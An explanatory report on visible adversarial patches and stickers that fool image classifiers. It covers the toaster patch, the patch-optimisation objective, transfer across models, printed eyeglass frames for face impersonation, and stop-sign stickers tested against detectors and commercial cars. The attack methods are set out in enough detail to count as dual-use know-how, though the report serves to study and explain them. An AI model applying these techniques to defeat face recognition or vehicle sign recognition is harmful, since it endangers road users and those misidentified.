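# Visible adversarial patches and stickers: cues that people see and disregard but vision models use

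## What is a visible adversarial patch?

An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded pattern that someone puts into a scene, or pastes over part of a digital image, to change a computer vision model's output. In the standard example, from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. They ran the picture through VGG16, an image classifier (a model that gives an image one label from a fixed list), which labeled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, VGG16 labeled it "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

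A visible adversarial patch is meant to mislead an image classifier. People can see the patch, but it doesn't change their answer about what they are looking at. Most earlier work on misleading classifiers dealt with changes that people can barely notice, if at all. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a recent paper on defences, describes physical patches as small posters or stickers that an attacker places on objects. Other researchers have put patterns on eyeglass frames and stop signs.

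### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue) of each pixel. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 numbers. The classifier passes them through many layers of arithmetic, using weights set during training, and produces a raw score, called a logit, for each label it can assign. VGG16 uses the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it produces 1,000 logits.

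A last step, the softmax function, turns logits into probabilities. If z_c is the logit for label c, the probability for that label is

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000))

and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. Since the probabilities must add up to one, a label can lose probability while its own logit stays exactly where it was. It is enough for another logit to rise. "Toaster, 99%" means that the toaster term was about 99 times as large as the other 999 terms put together. It does not mean that the score for "banana" had collapsed, though it may have.

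The confidence figure is also comparative. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) interprets such confidence as meaning roughly that the label fits better than the other available labels, which doesn't establish that the picture shows the object.

### Small changes everywhere, large changes in one place

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For every image they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich". Many of the altered images also misled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images.

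Because of this history, many definitions require the change to be small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural input plus a small, well-crafted change, so slight that the two pictures can look identical. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define it more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The broader definition is more useful here because it applies whether or not people can see the change. It also fits what attackers need, since Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that could be attacked only with an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case. The banana photograph is an adversarial example under their definition. Its designers chose the wrong label, "toaster", in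 advance, and this chosen label is called the target class.

Hidden and visible changes obey different rules. Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, each as a list of numbers. The usual rule for a hidden change is a limit on the maximum norm:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε

In words, every number in the image may change, but none by more than ε. In the most famous example, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after such a change. Their ε was about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

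Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small steps can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, with weights of average size m. Changing every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by εmn. If ε is 1/255, n is 120,000 and m is 0.01 (an invented figure), the score rises by about 4.7. If that score is a logit and the others stay the same, the odds of its label are multiplied by about 110, even though no number in the image has changed by more than one step in 255. Real networks are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them to be vulnerable in the same way.

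A patch changes only a chosen region of an image, but the designer can set the numbers there to any value an image can hold. In an image of 120,000 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness), a bounded perturbation that changes every number by 1/255 adds up to about 470 units of change. A patch covering one hundredth of that image changes only 1,200 numbers, but it can change each by as much as 1, for a total of up to 1,200 units.

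The limit ε is a poor measure of what people can see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most images, a large one by any such norm. People can also see some changes that stay within a conventional-looking limit. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people rarely spotted the weakest perturbations but did far better once ε reached 8/255.

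A local patch is not always visible, either. *IAP* (2025) describes a way to make patches that blend into the picture. In its test, 28 people with a background in machine learning viewed pairs of clean and altered images and could answer "both look clean". They picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time for the blended patches and 94.5% of the time for patches from a comparison method. The argument below concerns only patches that people plainly see.

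### Detecting, recognising and counting as evidence

A cue is any part or property of an image that might bear on the answer. People can detect a cue by noticing that something is there, recognise something in it, as when a blotch looks like a frog, and count it as evidence by letting it change their answer. Writing about adversarial images often confuses these three responses, which leads to mistakes because each can occur without the others.

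Detection is the easiest to test. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), 50 online participants judged whether two images were completely identical. With a weak perturbation, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures only whether people noticed the pattern, not how they would have interpreted it if they had been able to see it.

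A pattern can have recognisable content and still be too faint for anyone to notice in a picture. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the faint perturbations that several networks yield for the same image, so that the noise specific to each network largely cancelled out. The averaged perturbations contained shapes that people can identify, such as a frog shape for a photograph of a tree frog.

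People can easily see the toaster sticker, and they may also recognise what it resembles. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) remark that the sticker "looks quite like a toaster". But people can see a likeness without accepting the label, just as a cloud, in Zhou and Firestone's example, can look like a dog without looking as though it *is* a dog. Brown and colleagues suggest that people might take a patch for a piece of art. They would then also be recognising something in the sticker without changing how they label the image.

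This leaves the cue's evidential weight, which is how much it changes the answer a person or model gives. In the banana photograph without the sticker, the model gave "banana" a probability of 97%, so "toaster" had at most 3%, or odds of 3 to 97. With the sticker, the odds of "toaster" were 99 to 1, at least 3,000 times higher. For a person asked to name the object beside the notebook, the odds presumably wouldn't change.

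A humanly irrelevant cue is something people can see but do not count as evidence for or against a category. Irrelevance is always relative to the category in question, so a sticker that is irrelevant to one category is still excellent evidence for the category "sticker". A cue can be irrelevant whether or not people notice it or find a resemblance in it.

The claim that people disregard a patch can only be confirmed by testing people. Brown and colleagues tested their patches on models and ran no experiment with human subjects. They assumed that people would still see a banana on a table as a banana, which is probably safe but untested. The assumption would be less safe for patches that obscure the object or closely resemble the target class.

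### The argument from the limits of eyesight

If a cue changes a model's answer but not a person's, the person may have seen the cue and disregarded it, or may not have seen it at all. Only the first case would show that the person and the model differ in what they treat as evidence.

Limited eyesight is always a possible explanation when people don't respond to an invisible perturbation. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may miss such changes because of low-level limits on acuity, resolution and sensitivity to contrast, whatever concepts they use to sort objects. Firestone adds that a classifier takes in the image file itself, while a person looks at a screen through a lens and a retina, and information can be lost at each stage. Some published perturbations are too small to flip a single bit on an 8-bit colour display. The screen then shows exactly the same picture as before, so we can't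 learn anything about a person's concept of a panda from their failure to respond. Firestone writes that anyone interested in information processing is interested in "processing done by the mind, not the eye".

Firestone describes a study suggesting that people and classifiers respond differently to altered images partly because classifiers lack anything like a human eye. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers, then searched for perturbations that would still fool them. To turn "cat" into "dog", the perturbation had to add features that look doglike to people too, and people who saw the altered images only briefly tended to classify them as dogs. Firestone notes that this need not explain every case in which people are unaffected.

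The limits of eyesight probably don't explain every case in which people fail to respond to a perturbation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that subtle changes can influence people too, and note that an observer might dismiss such a change as a harmless imaging artifact. If people dismiss a change, they have perceived at least some of it. But as long as poor eyesight could explain why people ignored a perturbation, that perturbation alone can't show that people and models weigh evidence differently.

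When a visible patch is placed beside a banana, people can point to the sticker, describe its colours and peel it off the table. They don't answer "toaster", as a fooled vision model does, but this isn't because they failed to see the sticker.

A person can see that a patch is there without resolving every detail of its texture, and a model might depend on detail that someone standing across the room cannot make out. Zhou and Firestone also note that some digital attacks use pixel values outside the range that an image can display, so a person sees a noisy square but not everything in it that the network receives. Printing avoids this second problem, because a sticker can only contribute what a printer can put on paper and a camera can photograph. This is a reason to give printed patches more weight than purely digital ones in this argument.

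### What visibility leaves open

Even with a large, sharp, printed patch, the person and the classifier may be doing different tasks. VGG16 has to give one of 1,000 labels, and it has none for "banana next to a strange sticker" or "looks like a toaster but isn't one". People looking at the same table can say either of these things. Training adds to the mismatch because, as Brown and colleagues explain, the standard classification task treats only one label as true even when a photograph contains several items. A person asked about the fruit is answering a narrower question than the one the classifier learned to answer.

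The choice of labels also matters for people. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed participants ten abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, and asked them to pick one of four labels for each. When the other three labels were chosen at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the experimenters instead chose labels for objects that shared some visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano". The patterns were the same in both conditions, so the labels offered can considerably change how closely people appear to agree with a model. They cannot fully explain the difference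 between people and the network, though, because the network had put more than 99% of its confidence on its label with all 1,000 options available.

People can also look at the table for as long as they like, notice that the odd object is flat and printed, and draw on what they know about stickers, while VGG16 makes a single pass from pixels to logits. Firestone suggests that such networks may correspond better to fast, early vision than to slower, more flexible thought. If so, it would be fairer to compare the model's output with a person's answer after a brief glimpse.

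## How is a patch made to work on any image?

Goodfellow and colleagues computed their panda perturbation for one photograph. The designer of a sticker doesn't know in advance what else will be on the table, how far away the camera will be or which way round the sticker will lie. Brown and colleagues therefore searched for a single pattern that works well on average over many random pictures and placements.

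### Adjusting the patch instead of the model

To train a classifier, engineers run labelled images through it and let an algorithm nudge its weights until its answers improve. To make a patch, they freeze the weights and let the algorithm nudge the numbers in the patch. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a photograph at random, along with a random position, size and rotation for the patch.
2. Turn and resize the patch accordingly and paste it over the photograph.
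3. Run the result through the classifier and read off the probability of the target class.
4. Work out, for every number in the patch, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the logarithm of that probability. This list of slopes is the gradient.
5. Move every number a little in the favourable direction and start again.

The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop of this kind as the common basis of otherwise very different patches. Researchers stop the loop when the target class reaches a chosen probability, when progress stalls or after a fixed number of rounds.

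The pasting step is simple enough to write down. If x is the photograph and q is the patch after turning, resizing and moving, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ q

where m is a mask, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Outside the mask the photograph stays as it was. Inside it, nothing of the photograph survives. Because the formula contains only additions and multiplications, the algorithm can trace the effect of each patch number all the way to the classifier's output.

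### The objective, symbol by symbol

Brown and colleagues state the goal of the whole search in one line:

p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here p is a candidate patch, not a probability as in the softmax formula. X is the collection of training photographs, T the range of permitted rotations and sizes, and L the range of positions. The notation x∼X means "draw x at random from X", and likewise for t and l. A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the patch p transformed by t and pasted at l. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class ŷ for that picture. E is the expectation, the average over all the random draws, and "arg max" selects the patch with the highest average, which is p̂.

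The averaging over rotations, sizes and positions comes from expectation over transformation, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used for 3D-printed objects. Brown and colleagues also average over the photographs. A pattern that works only by combining with the edge of a particular banana, or only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid, does poorly on average because the background and alignment change with each draw. The patterns that do well raise the target class's score nearly wherever they are placed.

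"Any image" here means images and placements like those sampled during training. Brown and colleagues advise readers who print their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) followed the 2017 set-up in limiting rotation to 22.5 degrees either way, and kept their patches away from the image borders.

### Why the average is taken over logarithms

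Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone tries two patches in three placements each. With patch A, the model gives the target class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.15. With patch B, it gives 0.70 every time. A would rank higher on a plain average, with 0.71 against 0.70 for B.

The difference between A and B is clearer in the natural logarithms. For A they are about −0.01, −0.01 and −1.90, with a mean of −0.64. B has a higher mean, −0.36, so it scores better on the objective. A designer would want this result, because a label with a probability of 0.70 must be the classifier's top choice. B therefore succeeds in all three placements, while A probably fails in the third.

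The logarithm also makes the search focus almost entirely on the placements where the patch is failing. By the softmax formula, the log-probability of the target class equals its own logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_c) over all labels. If the target logit rises by a small amount h, the log-probability rises by (1 − Pr) × h. This is 0.85h in the placement where A has 0.15, but only 0.01h where A already has 0.99. A search on plain probabilities would have almost no slope to follow when the patch fails completely. At a probability of 0.001, roughly where a random pattern would start among 1,000 labels, the same rise in the logit adds only 0.001h to the probability but 0.999h to its logarithm.

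A high average log-probability does not guarantee a high success rate. For example, one patch might give the target label probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.001 in three pictures, while another gives it 0.30 in each. The mean logarithms are −2.31 and −1.20, so the second patch scores higher on the objective, even if some other label has 0.60 in all three pictures and that patch never succeeds. Researchers therefore count successes separately.

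### The toaster experiment

Brown and colleagues made "toaster" patches for five classifiers trained on ImageNet: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained one patch on all five classifiers together and averaged its success over the five. They trained and tested other patches on a single classifier each. Both are white-box attacks, in which the designer has access to the model's inner workings. For a black-box test, without such access, they trained a patch on four of the classifiers and tested it on the fifth.

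For each patch size, the researchers pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test images. This sample size gives a margin of error of up to about five percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a patch that works from one that doesn't, but not to rank two methods with similar success rates.

Brown and colleagues note that a patch must be much larger to work reliably in the hardest setting (an unseen model, a chosen label, any image, any position) than in easier attacks. Other researchers had misled a classifier on most of the 32-by-32-pixel images they tested by changing a single pixel, about a thousandth of the picture. But they computed the change separately for each image and accepted any wrong label.

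As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster. It was far less effective than the patches at making the classifiers answer "toaster". This rules out the explanation that the sticker in the banana photograph works only because it looks like a small toaster, so any toaster picture of that size would do. Brown and colleagues take the result as a sign that the patch is more salient to the network than real objects are, a claim this report examines later.

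The comparison is a little uneven because an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the patch to raise the "toaster" score, while the control was a single toaster picture that nobody had tuned. A tougher control would be the photograph, from a large collection of toaster photographs, that classifiers respond to most strongly. It might narrow the gap, but it seems unlikely to close a large one.

### What the search selects for

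The objective contains a classifier, some photographs, a range of placements and a target class. It doesn't include how people see the patch, so it neither rewards a patch for looking meaningless or being disregarded nor penalises it for looking like a toaster. The gradient leads towards whichever pattern raises the target class's log-probability more, whether that is toaster-like curves and slots or a texture that means nothing to anyone.

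So a patch is a sample of whatever cues most affect the model's output, whether or not people disregard them. A working patch doesn't show that the model relies on nonsense, and when people do disregard a patch, that isn't because its designers filtered out everything meaningful.

Designers who care how a patch looks have to add a term for its appearance. One way, described by Brown and colleagues, is to require that no pixel value in the patch differ by more than ε from a chosen starting picture. They kept the patch close to a tie-dye pattern and cut it to the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patches retained much of their power. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues penalise a patch for differing from a natural-looking starting image, both in its pixels and in the features that a separate network extracts from it.

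Such terms usually make a patch less effective. A search restricted to tie-dye-like patterns chooses from a smaller set, and the best patch in that set can at most equal the best patch overall. Sharma and colleagues report that, across the field, patches became less effective the harder designers tried to hide them from people. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, call this a trilemma between effectiveness, stealth and robustness to changing conditions.

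### On paper and in someone else's app

Brown and colleagues printed the sticker in the banana photograph on an ordinary colour printer, and VGG16 was one of the five classifiers they had used to train it. They also tested the printed patch on Demitasse, a third-party phone app. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture, more than it does in the banana photograph.

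The app ran a model that had not been used to make the patch, and the patch now had to be printed and captured by a camera. Brown and colleagues suggest that the printing may be the cause, since they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well, but the test can't distinguish this from a failure to transfer to a new model.

### Does a patch work on models that did not shape it?

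Researchers say a patch "transfers" when it also works on a model that was not used to train it. A patch that works only on the model it was trained on may exploit an accident of that model's weights. If the patch transfers, the two models must respond to something in common.

The five classifiers from 2017 are a narrow test of this because all are convolutional networks, which build up a description of a picture from small neighbouring regions, and all learned from the same photographs. A wider test uses ten patches that Pintor and colleagues published, for target classes such as "plate", "banana" and "electric guitar". They trained each patch on three convolutional networks at once by adding their losses. Each patch covers 5% of the image, and twenty training photographs were enough to make it.

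In 2026, *The Unseen Adversaries* reported how the same ten patches do on ten classifiers:

| Classifier | Used to make the patches? | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Patch success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 66.6% | 10.5% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 64.6% | 8.4% | 26.3% |
| VGG-16 | No | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 76.5% | 47.4% | 10.9% |
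| Xception | No | 74.9% | 38.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | No | 78.1% | 51.6% | 4.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | No | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% |

"Success" here almost certainly means that the classifier gave the target class, which is how Pintor and colleagues define it. It can't mean any wrong label, because AlexNet mislabeled more than 90% of the patched images but the success rate is only 26%.

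On convolutional networks that the designers had not used, the patches lowered accuracy substantially but seldom produced the chosen label. VGG-16 lost 32 percentage points of accuracy, but the patches produced the target label on only 12% of images. Some of that loss must come from the patch covering part of the object, but the patches also raised the target class's score, though often not enough to make it the top label. On standard classifiers outside the original three, Pintor and colleagues found the target class among the top five or ten labels considerably more often than in first place.

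A little noise makes the patches much more effective. When *The Unseen Adversaries* combined them with random speckle, their success rate rose from 7% to about 30% on ResNet-50 and from 12% to about 39% on VGG-16. Plausibly, the noise weakens the evidence for the real object, so the same patch is now enough to change the model's prediction.

A patch's effect also depends on its position, which an average over positions hides. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, moved the same patches across ImageNet pictures in steps of two pixels. At random positions, the "plate" patch changed ResNet-50's answer on 39% of the images it had got right, and on 19% when they halved the patch's width. When they searched for the worst position in each image, the full-size patch changed 84% of the answers, and a version 10 pixels wide, which covers 0.2%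 of the picture, still changed 69%. The 84% and 69% figures count any change of label and come from trying thousands of positions per image, so they are weak evidence about "plate" in particular.

Patches can still cause errors in models that have had adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on images altered to mislead it, but they rarely make these models choose the target class, the label the attacker wants. Pintor and colleagues found that patches lowered the accuracy of such models about as much as that of standard ones, yet almost never produced the target class. In tests by Kimhi and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed its answer on 36% of images, hardly fewer than the standard version.

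The patches barely affected the models in the last two rows of the table, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. Both are vision transformers, which cut a picture into squares and pass information between them. Patches made for a transformer can still fool it. Kazoom and colleagues made patches covering 8% of the image, and at random positions these produced the target class 88% of the time on ViT-B/16, compared with 9% on ResNet-50. They describe their attack as black-box, but the loss they minimise contains the attacked model's own probabilities, so the figures measure what a patch can do to the model it was trained on. The figures are also erratic. Smaller patches on the related ViT-B/32 succeeded 98% of the time in the centre of the image, but 33% of the time at positions chosen to be especially effective.

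Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report a similar result for four transformers that they had tuned to tell pictures of people from other pictures. With a patch in view, DINOv3, a recent model from Meta, missed 65% of the people, and the other three missed between 40% and nearly 100%. Cools and colleagues present this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they trained a new patch for each model, so it was the method that transferred rather than the patches. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the picture, enough to hide much of a person.

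The near-zero rows are therefore probably due to the models the patches were made on. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP encoders, which learn to match pictures with captions. Faint perturbations of the whole image transferred poorly from convolutional encoders to transformers, but did transfer from transformers to convolutional encoders. Using more encoders also helped. Perturbations made on one encoder removed an average of 48% of the accuracy of nine unseen encoders, while those made using a pool of 64 removed 76%. Huang and colleagues report that a larger pool also helps with visible patches. The patches in the table were made on only three small convolutional networks, so the table may understate how much different models have in common.

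Patches seem to transfer even less reliably outside classification. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, and found that a patch was practically useful only against the model it was trained on. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) targeted OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written commands. Patches transferred substantially better from a model with the same image encoder (the part that turns pixels into features) than from one that shared only the language component. In the same tests, a random, unoptimised patch cut the robot's average success rate from 69% to 49%, so a good part of the harm came from simply having an odd object in view.

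## How well do printed glasses and stickers work on real objects?

Unlike a digital patch, a printed patch must still work after it has been printed and photographed. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) let an algorithm alter every pixel of a face in a digital photograph. A face-recognition network misidentified all twenty people they tried, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation added an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than thirteen times as much, which would obscure such a faint change. Changes to real objects therefore need to be large enough for a camera to register, and people can usually see those too.

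### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues changed only the front of a pair of eyeglass frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of each 224-by-224-pixel image, or roughly 3,300 pixels.

The researchers started from a 39-layer network that Parkhi and colleagues had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. It hadn't been trained to recognise the people who would wear the glasses, so they kept its first 37 layers and trained new final layers for two smaller groups. One group had ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The other had 143, made up of 140 celebrities and the three researchers who would wear the frames. Both new networks identified about 97% of test photographs correctly.

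The search for a pattern works much like the search for the toaster patch. It looks for one set of colours that succeeds across many photographs of the same wearer, and it shifts and tilts the frames slightly in each round because glasses move on a face. Sharif and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss. The smoothness term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours gradual changes of colour that cameras capture more reliably than abrupt ones. The printability term multiplies a pixel's distances from thirty colours that the printer can produce, so the penalty is close to zero if the pixel matches any one of them.

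The researchers tried both to evade recognition, which only required the wearer to be misidentified as someone else, and to impersonate a particular person, whom they had picked at random beforehand. The three wearers stood at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows, and changed pose slightly. The researchers photographed each wearer 30 to 50 times per session.

| Network | Wearer | Evaded recognition | Person to impersonate | Taken for that person | Same, with a confidence threshold |
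|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C (larger frames) | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts only photographs in which the network gave the target a probability above a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger. Operators of such systems use thresholds to reject doubtful matches.

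Evading recognition was easy, but it is weaker evidence than impersonation. The researchers compared the evasion results with photographs taken without the printed frames, so any strange pair of glasses might have produced some of the effect. When they tested Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, randomly coloured glasses were enough to evade recognition in several images. Impersonation is much harder to explain this way, because an arbitrary pair of glasses would be very unlikely to make a network pick John Malkovich out of 143 people in every photograph of wearer A.

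Impersonation success also varied widely. For two of the six wearer-target pairs, impersonation worked only about one time in six, and never with a threshold. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some people are especially hard for some wearers to impersonate, but three wearers and six targets are too few to show what makes a target hard.

With the standard frames, wearer C did not evade recognition by the ten-person network in any photograph. He succeeded only with larger frames, which covered 10% of the image. He was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues conjecture that this made the network likely to identify anyone in glasses as wearer C. If they are right, glasses were already evidence of his identity for the network before anyone optimised their colours, although people know that anyone can wear glasses.

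In a further test, on Face++, the researchers had no access to the model's inner workings and saw only the three most likely names, with a confidence score for each. They pasted glasses onto digital photographs and kept adjusting the colours based on these results. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, taking an average of 25 to 134 queries each. The test shows that access to the model's inner workings isn't essential. Because the researchers didn't print these glasses, it doesn't show that the patterns would still work when printed and photographed.

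The researchers wanted the frames to be inconspicuous, but they left it to later studies to test whether bystanders would find them so.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The distance between the glasses and the camera hardly changed during these tests. A road sign starts as a speck in the picture and grows as the car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make stickers that would work throughout the approach. Their search looks for the δ that minimises

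λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_{x_i∼X^V} [ J( f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y* ) ]

Here δ is the change of colour at each point of the sign. The first term keeps this change small, and λ sets that term's weight. NPS is Sharif and colleagues' printability term. The last term averages the loss over X^V, a collection of pictures of the sign. For each picture x_i, the function T_i tilts and resizes the stickers to match the sign. The classifier f then labels the result, and the loss J is low if the output is close to the target class y*.

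Brown and colleagues had rotated and resized their patch by computer. Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs at various distances and angles and in different light, because simulated changes can miss some of the effects of photographing a real object. They then cropped the images and changed their brightness by computer.

M is a mask, as in the formula for pasting a patch, and it limits the changes to a permitted shape. Eykholt and colleagues shaped one version of the mask like graffiti because they assumed that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it. Since the mask's position affected the results, they first searched for changes across the whole sign, then put the stickers where those changes were concentrated. They suggest that an object has strong and weak features for a classifier, and that the stickers exploit the weak ones.

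These stickers are easier to design than the toaster patch, which had to work in pictures of anything. They need to work on only one object, and the search can use whatever the sign itself contributes to the classifier's scores.

Eykholt and colleagues tested black and white stickers on a real stop sign with LISA-CNN, a small network they had built to distinguish 17 types of American road sign. It labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45", the target class, in all fifteen laboratory photographs, which were taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Its confidence in that label ranged from 37% to 79%. In the closest case, "Speed Limit 45" scored 37% and "Stop" scored 31%, so the stickers had not removed all the evidence for a stop sign. Another set of stickers, shaped to spell LOVE and HATE, produced the target label in ten of fifteen photographs.

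For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until they had passed it, driving at up to 20 miles per hour. They ran every tenth frame through the classifier. With the black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier gave the target label to 84.8% of these frames, while it labelled a clean sign correctly in every frame. A second classifier, which they had trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, labelled a sign with similar stickers "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the laboratory photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

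These are high rates, but the researchers had built both classifiers and made the stickers with full access to them. They also cropped every picture by hand to frame the sign much like the signs in the search. When they later used looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. They still caused some wrong label 90% of the time on the first and 100% on the second.

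Stickers have also worked against a classifier that the researchers didn't build themselves. Eykholt and colleagues made stickers for Inception-v3, one of the five networks in the toaster experiment. One sticker made the network label a microwave "phone" in nine of ten photographs, and another made it label a coffee mug "cash machine" in ten of fourteen.

Gilmer and colleagues object that the stop-sign stickers are far from subtle, and that someone who wants a car to miss a sign can more easily cover it with a bag or knock it over. They add that self-driving cars must already cope with missing signs, since some blow over in the wind. This is a good reason to doubt that the stickers make roads much more dangerous. But a bag would also hide the sign from a human driver, while the stickers leave the red octagon and the word STOP in view, so they can reveal a difference between people and models.

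### Do the same stickers fool a detector?

Nobody crops a car's camera images by hand, so to read road signs the car needs an object detector, a model that locates and labels multiple objects in an image. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates because Lu and colleagues considered the result too clear to need statistics.

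Lu and colleagues offer several explanations. Cropping a picture closely to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the classifier receives nearly the same picture each time. Detectors draw much looser boxes. A common test accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The stickers can therefore appear in different places relative to the box, and a pattern that depends on its exact position will fail. Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers also received signs at only 32 by 32 pixels, so a few altered pixels made up a larger share of the input. A detector may also use the sign's surroundings, which a tight crop removes.

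However, the stickers in this test might simply have failed to transfer to YOLO and Faster R-CNN, because Eykholt and colleagues had optimised them on their own classifiers. In an earlier paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu and colleagues had tried patterns made for a detector and found that it rarely misread them in footage from a moving car. But they had printed these signs smaller than a real stop sign, and the prints came out blurrier. In a stationary test, YOLO missed both the altered and the unaltered prints from 1.5 metres away, so the test can't tell us much about the effect of the patterns.

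Eykholt and colleagues' looser crops partly answer the objection about boxes, since the stickers kept most of their power. Lu and colleagues had claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector. By the end of 2017, Eykholt and colleagues had reported that an improved version of their method worked on YOLO. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) agreed that cropping had probably been a poor stand-in for the way detectors choose their boxes.

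Later measurements show that detectors can be fooled. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt three published attacks that aim to make a sign undetectable, including a 2018 version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. The attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on the models used to make the patterns. These results contradict Lu and colleagues' suggestion that the structure of detectors might rule out such patterns, though Lu and colleagues were right that results for cropped signs don't automatically carry over to detectors.

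### Commercial cars

A laboratory test of a detector covers only one component of a car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers had no access to the system's inner workings, and they report that their altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled it in real driving conditions. They designed the changes to be less noticeable to people, so the result is weaker evidence about cues that people plainly see and disregard.

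Wang and colleagues ran a much broader test, which they presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference. They tested four vehicle models, which they did not name, from among the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. They put stickers on stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed-limit signs to try to stop the cars from recognising them. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers using publicly available models and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

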